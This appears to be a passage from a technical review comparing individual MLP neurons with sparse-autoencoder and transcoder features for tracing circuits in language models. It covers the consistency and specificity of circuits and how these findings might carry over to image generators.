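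In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits were again about a hundred times smaller when the neurons came from inside the MLPs, approaching the size of the SAE circuits. Using an SAE with four times as many features made little difference. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. The Gemma results support the choice of neurons more clearly than they show that neurons fully equal SAE features.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

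Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons in a circuit can be interpreted by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An earlier study had found groups of dictionary features for these steps in a different model.

The automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them by reading descriptions written by a language model, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

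Changing the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. For Dallas, the answer would be "Texas" instead of "Austin". A single neuron can therefore control a recognisable step in the model's reasoning.

However, this clear result depends on many choices by the researchers. They chose the 23 neurons, 9 percent of the circuit, because the neurons' descriptions made sense. They also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand and set the edit strength separately for each group. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

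Arora and colleagues also argue that neurons are more faithful to the model because they leave no reconstruction error. A circuit of SAE features may need to include an error term, which contains everything the SAE missed and has no interpretation of its own. Exact reconstruction helps anyone who wants a full account of a computation, but it isn't evidence that neurons are monosemantic, since a full set of principal components, or even of random perpendicular axes, also reconstructs an activation exactly.

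### Sparse circuits of polysemantic neurons

A behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even when those neurons are not specific to it. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and train stations could belong to the agreement circuit. The tests of faithfulness and completeness would not reveal its response to train stations, because none of the test sentences mentions one.

The neurons in the agreement circuit seem to have such other meanings. One of the neurons with the largest effect just before the verb activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates positively at the end of phrases that join two names with "and", and negatively on plural forms in languages other than English. A neuron's activation in these MLPs can have either sign, so the neuron has two ends, like a principal component, and a fair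 test would describe each end separately. Some single ends also look mixed. For example, the automatic description of one combines the word "intellectually" with the word "and".

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this more systematically in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few features at a time. They treated the two ends of each neuron as separate units and kept only the strongest activations on each token. They then measured how easy it is to tell text that activates one unit from text that activates others.

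Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features on examples from the top of their activation range, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several groups that each made sense on their own. So the neurons are specific when strongly active and polysemantic otherwise. The sofa channel in the living-room GAN, which was mostly active on ceilings, showed the same pattern.

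Learned features were far better than neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 76 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Yet the chosen neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on the usual statistical measure of how well they separated text with the phrase from text without it. A unit can therefore have an excellent probing score even if it mainly responds to something else.

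The same study also found overlap between neurons and dictionary features. In 13 public transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. These features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. They were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, which suggests that the dictionary kept the neuron's direction but dropped many of its weaker activations.

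Two training runs of a transcoder with about 260,000 features, each from a different random starting point, had roughly 20,400 features in common, and 12,600 of those matched a neuron. Features that match neurons may be the most reproducible part of what such transcoders learn. In early layers, however, few features matched neurons.

### Do circuits recur, and are they specific?

If a circuit describes how a model does addition, mostly the same units should matter for every sum, and removing them should hurt addition more than other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both properties for six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic, and naming who received an object.

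They first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution scores. The circuit for the whole task consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, the researchers set a circuit to zero and computed

gap = accuracy lost on its own task − average accuracy lost on that task when removing another task's circuit

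Across five models, neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but inconsistent between examples. Intervening on a neuron circuit damaged its own task more than other tasks, by 27 to 29 percentage points depending on the attribution method, but typically only about 4 percent of an example's neurons belonged to the task circuit. Circuits built from attention heads and whole MLPs, which are larger components, recurred from example to example, but intervening on them damaged other tasks about as much as their own.

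Li and Subramani repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features from the residual stream. The gap below is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy on each task.

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task circuit | not comparable | 2,242 | 226 |

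SAE features had no advantage in specificity. They were more consistent, mostly because of the addition task, where consistency was 4 percent for neurons and 41 percent for features. The difference was small in the other five tasks.

The feature circuits were bound to be smaller, partly because the researchers drew them from a smaller pool. For neurons, they took the top 10 percent of all neurons in the model, or about 24,000. For SAE features, they counted only those whose activation differed between an example and its altered version, so the top 10 percent was between about 1,100 and 3,100. Removing 226 features did about as much damage as removing 2,242 neurons, but removing fewer neurons might have done as much. The agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons.

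On the task of naming the recipient of an object, no kind of unit showed a specificity gap. Removing the 256 SAE features that the examples shared left the model's accuracy at 100 percent, whereas removing each example's own features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence pattern and that the features selecting the name differ from sentence to sentence. So an SAE dictionary can work well for swapping names, such as Bob and Vanessa, without having a general "recipient" feature.

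These results concern the specificity of whole circuits. A set of 2,000 polysemantic neurons could be specific to addition if the neurons have little else in common. The tasks were also short, with answers of a word or a number, and no model had more than four billion parameters.

### What carries over to image generators

The lesson that transfers most easily is to check which numbers a study uses as neurons. The comparisons in CLIP and DINOv2 used layer coordinates, so they probably understate how specific the networks' actual neurons are. The FLUX and SDXL Turbo studies tested neurons more fairly by taking them from inside the fully connected layers.

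RIEBench, the SDXL Turbo editing benchmark, may still have handicapped them, because its ranking of neurons ignored their effect on the output. In Llama, a better estimate of that effect was what brought neurons level with SAE features. For the edit from bunny to pig, one could let m be a classifier's score for "pig" minus its score for "bunny" and rank each neuron by

(v_pig − v_bunny) × ∂m/∂v

Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the image requires gradients through the rest of the generator, which is practical for a model that generates an image in only a few steps. The edits might then need far fewer neurons than the thousands originally used. SAE features should be ranked the same way, since this could improve their edits too.

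Polysemantic neurons may cause more trouble in images than in these language tasks. A sentence about parents and verbs is unlikely to involve a neuron's other meanings, but a picture of a church may contain trees, windows, sky and people, and an edit meant for the trees can change any of them. Restricting the edit to one area helps unless the neuron's meanings occur in the same place, as fur and colour do. The success of neurons in agreement circuits is therefore better evidence that they can explain how a generator makes one kind of object than that they can be used to edit it without side effects.

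Researchers have begun to trace circuits in image generators with learned dictionaries. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on three blocks of FLUX.1 Schnell and compared them with SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs. At equal sparsity, the transcoders reconstructed those outputs about as well as the SAEs or slightly better. This comparison doesn't show whether a learned dictionary is needed, because both methods use one. An easy way to test that would be to keep only the strongest neurons of the same MLPs, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did in language models.
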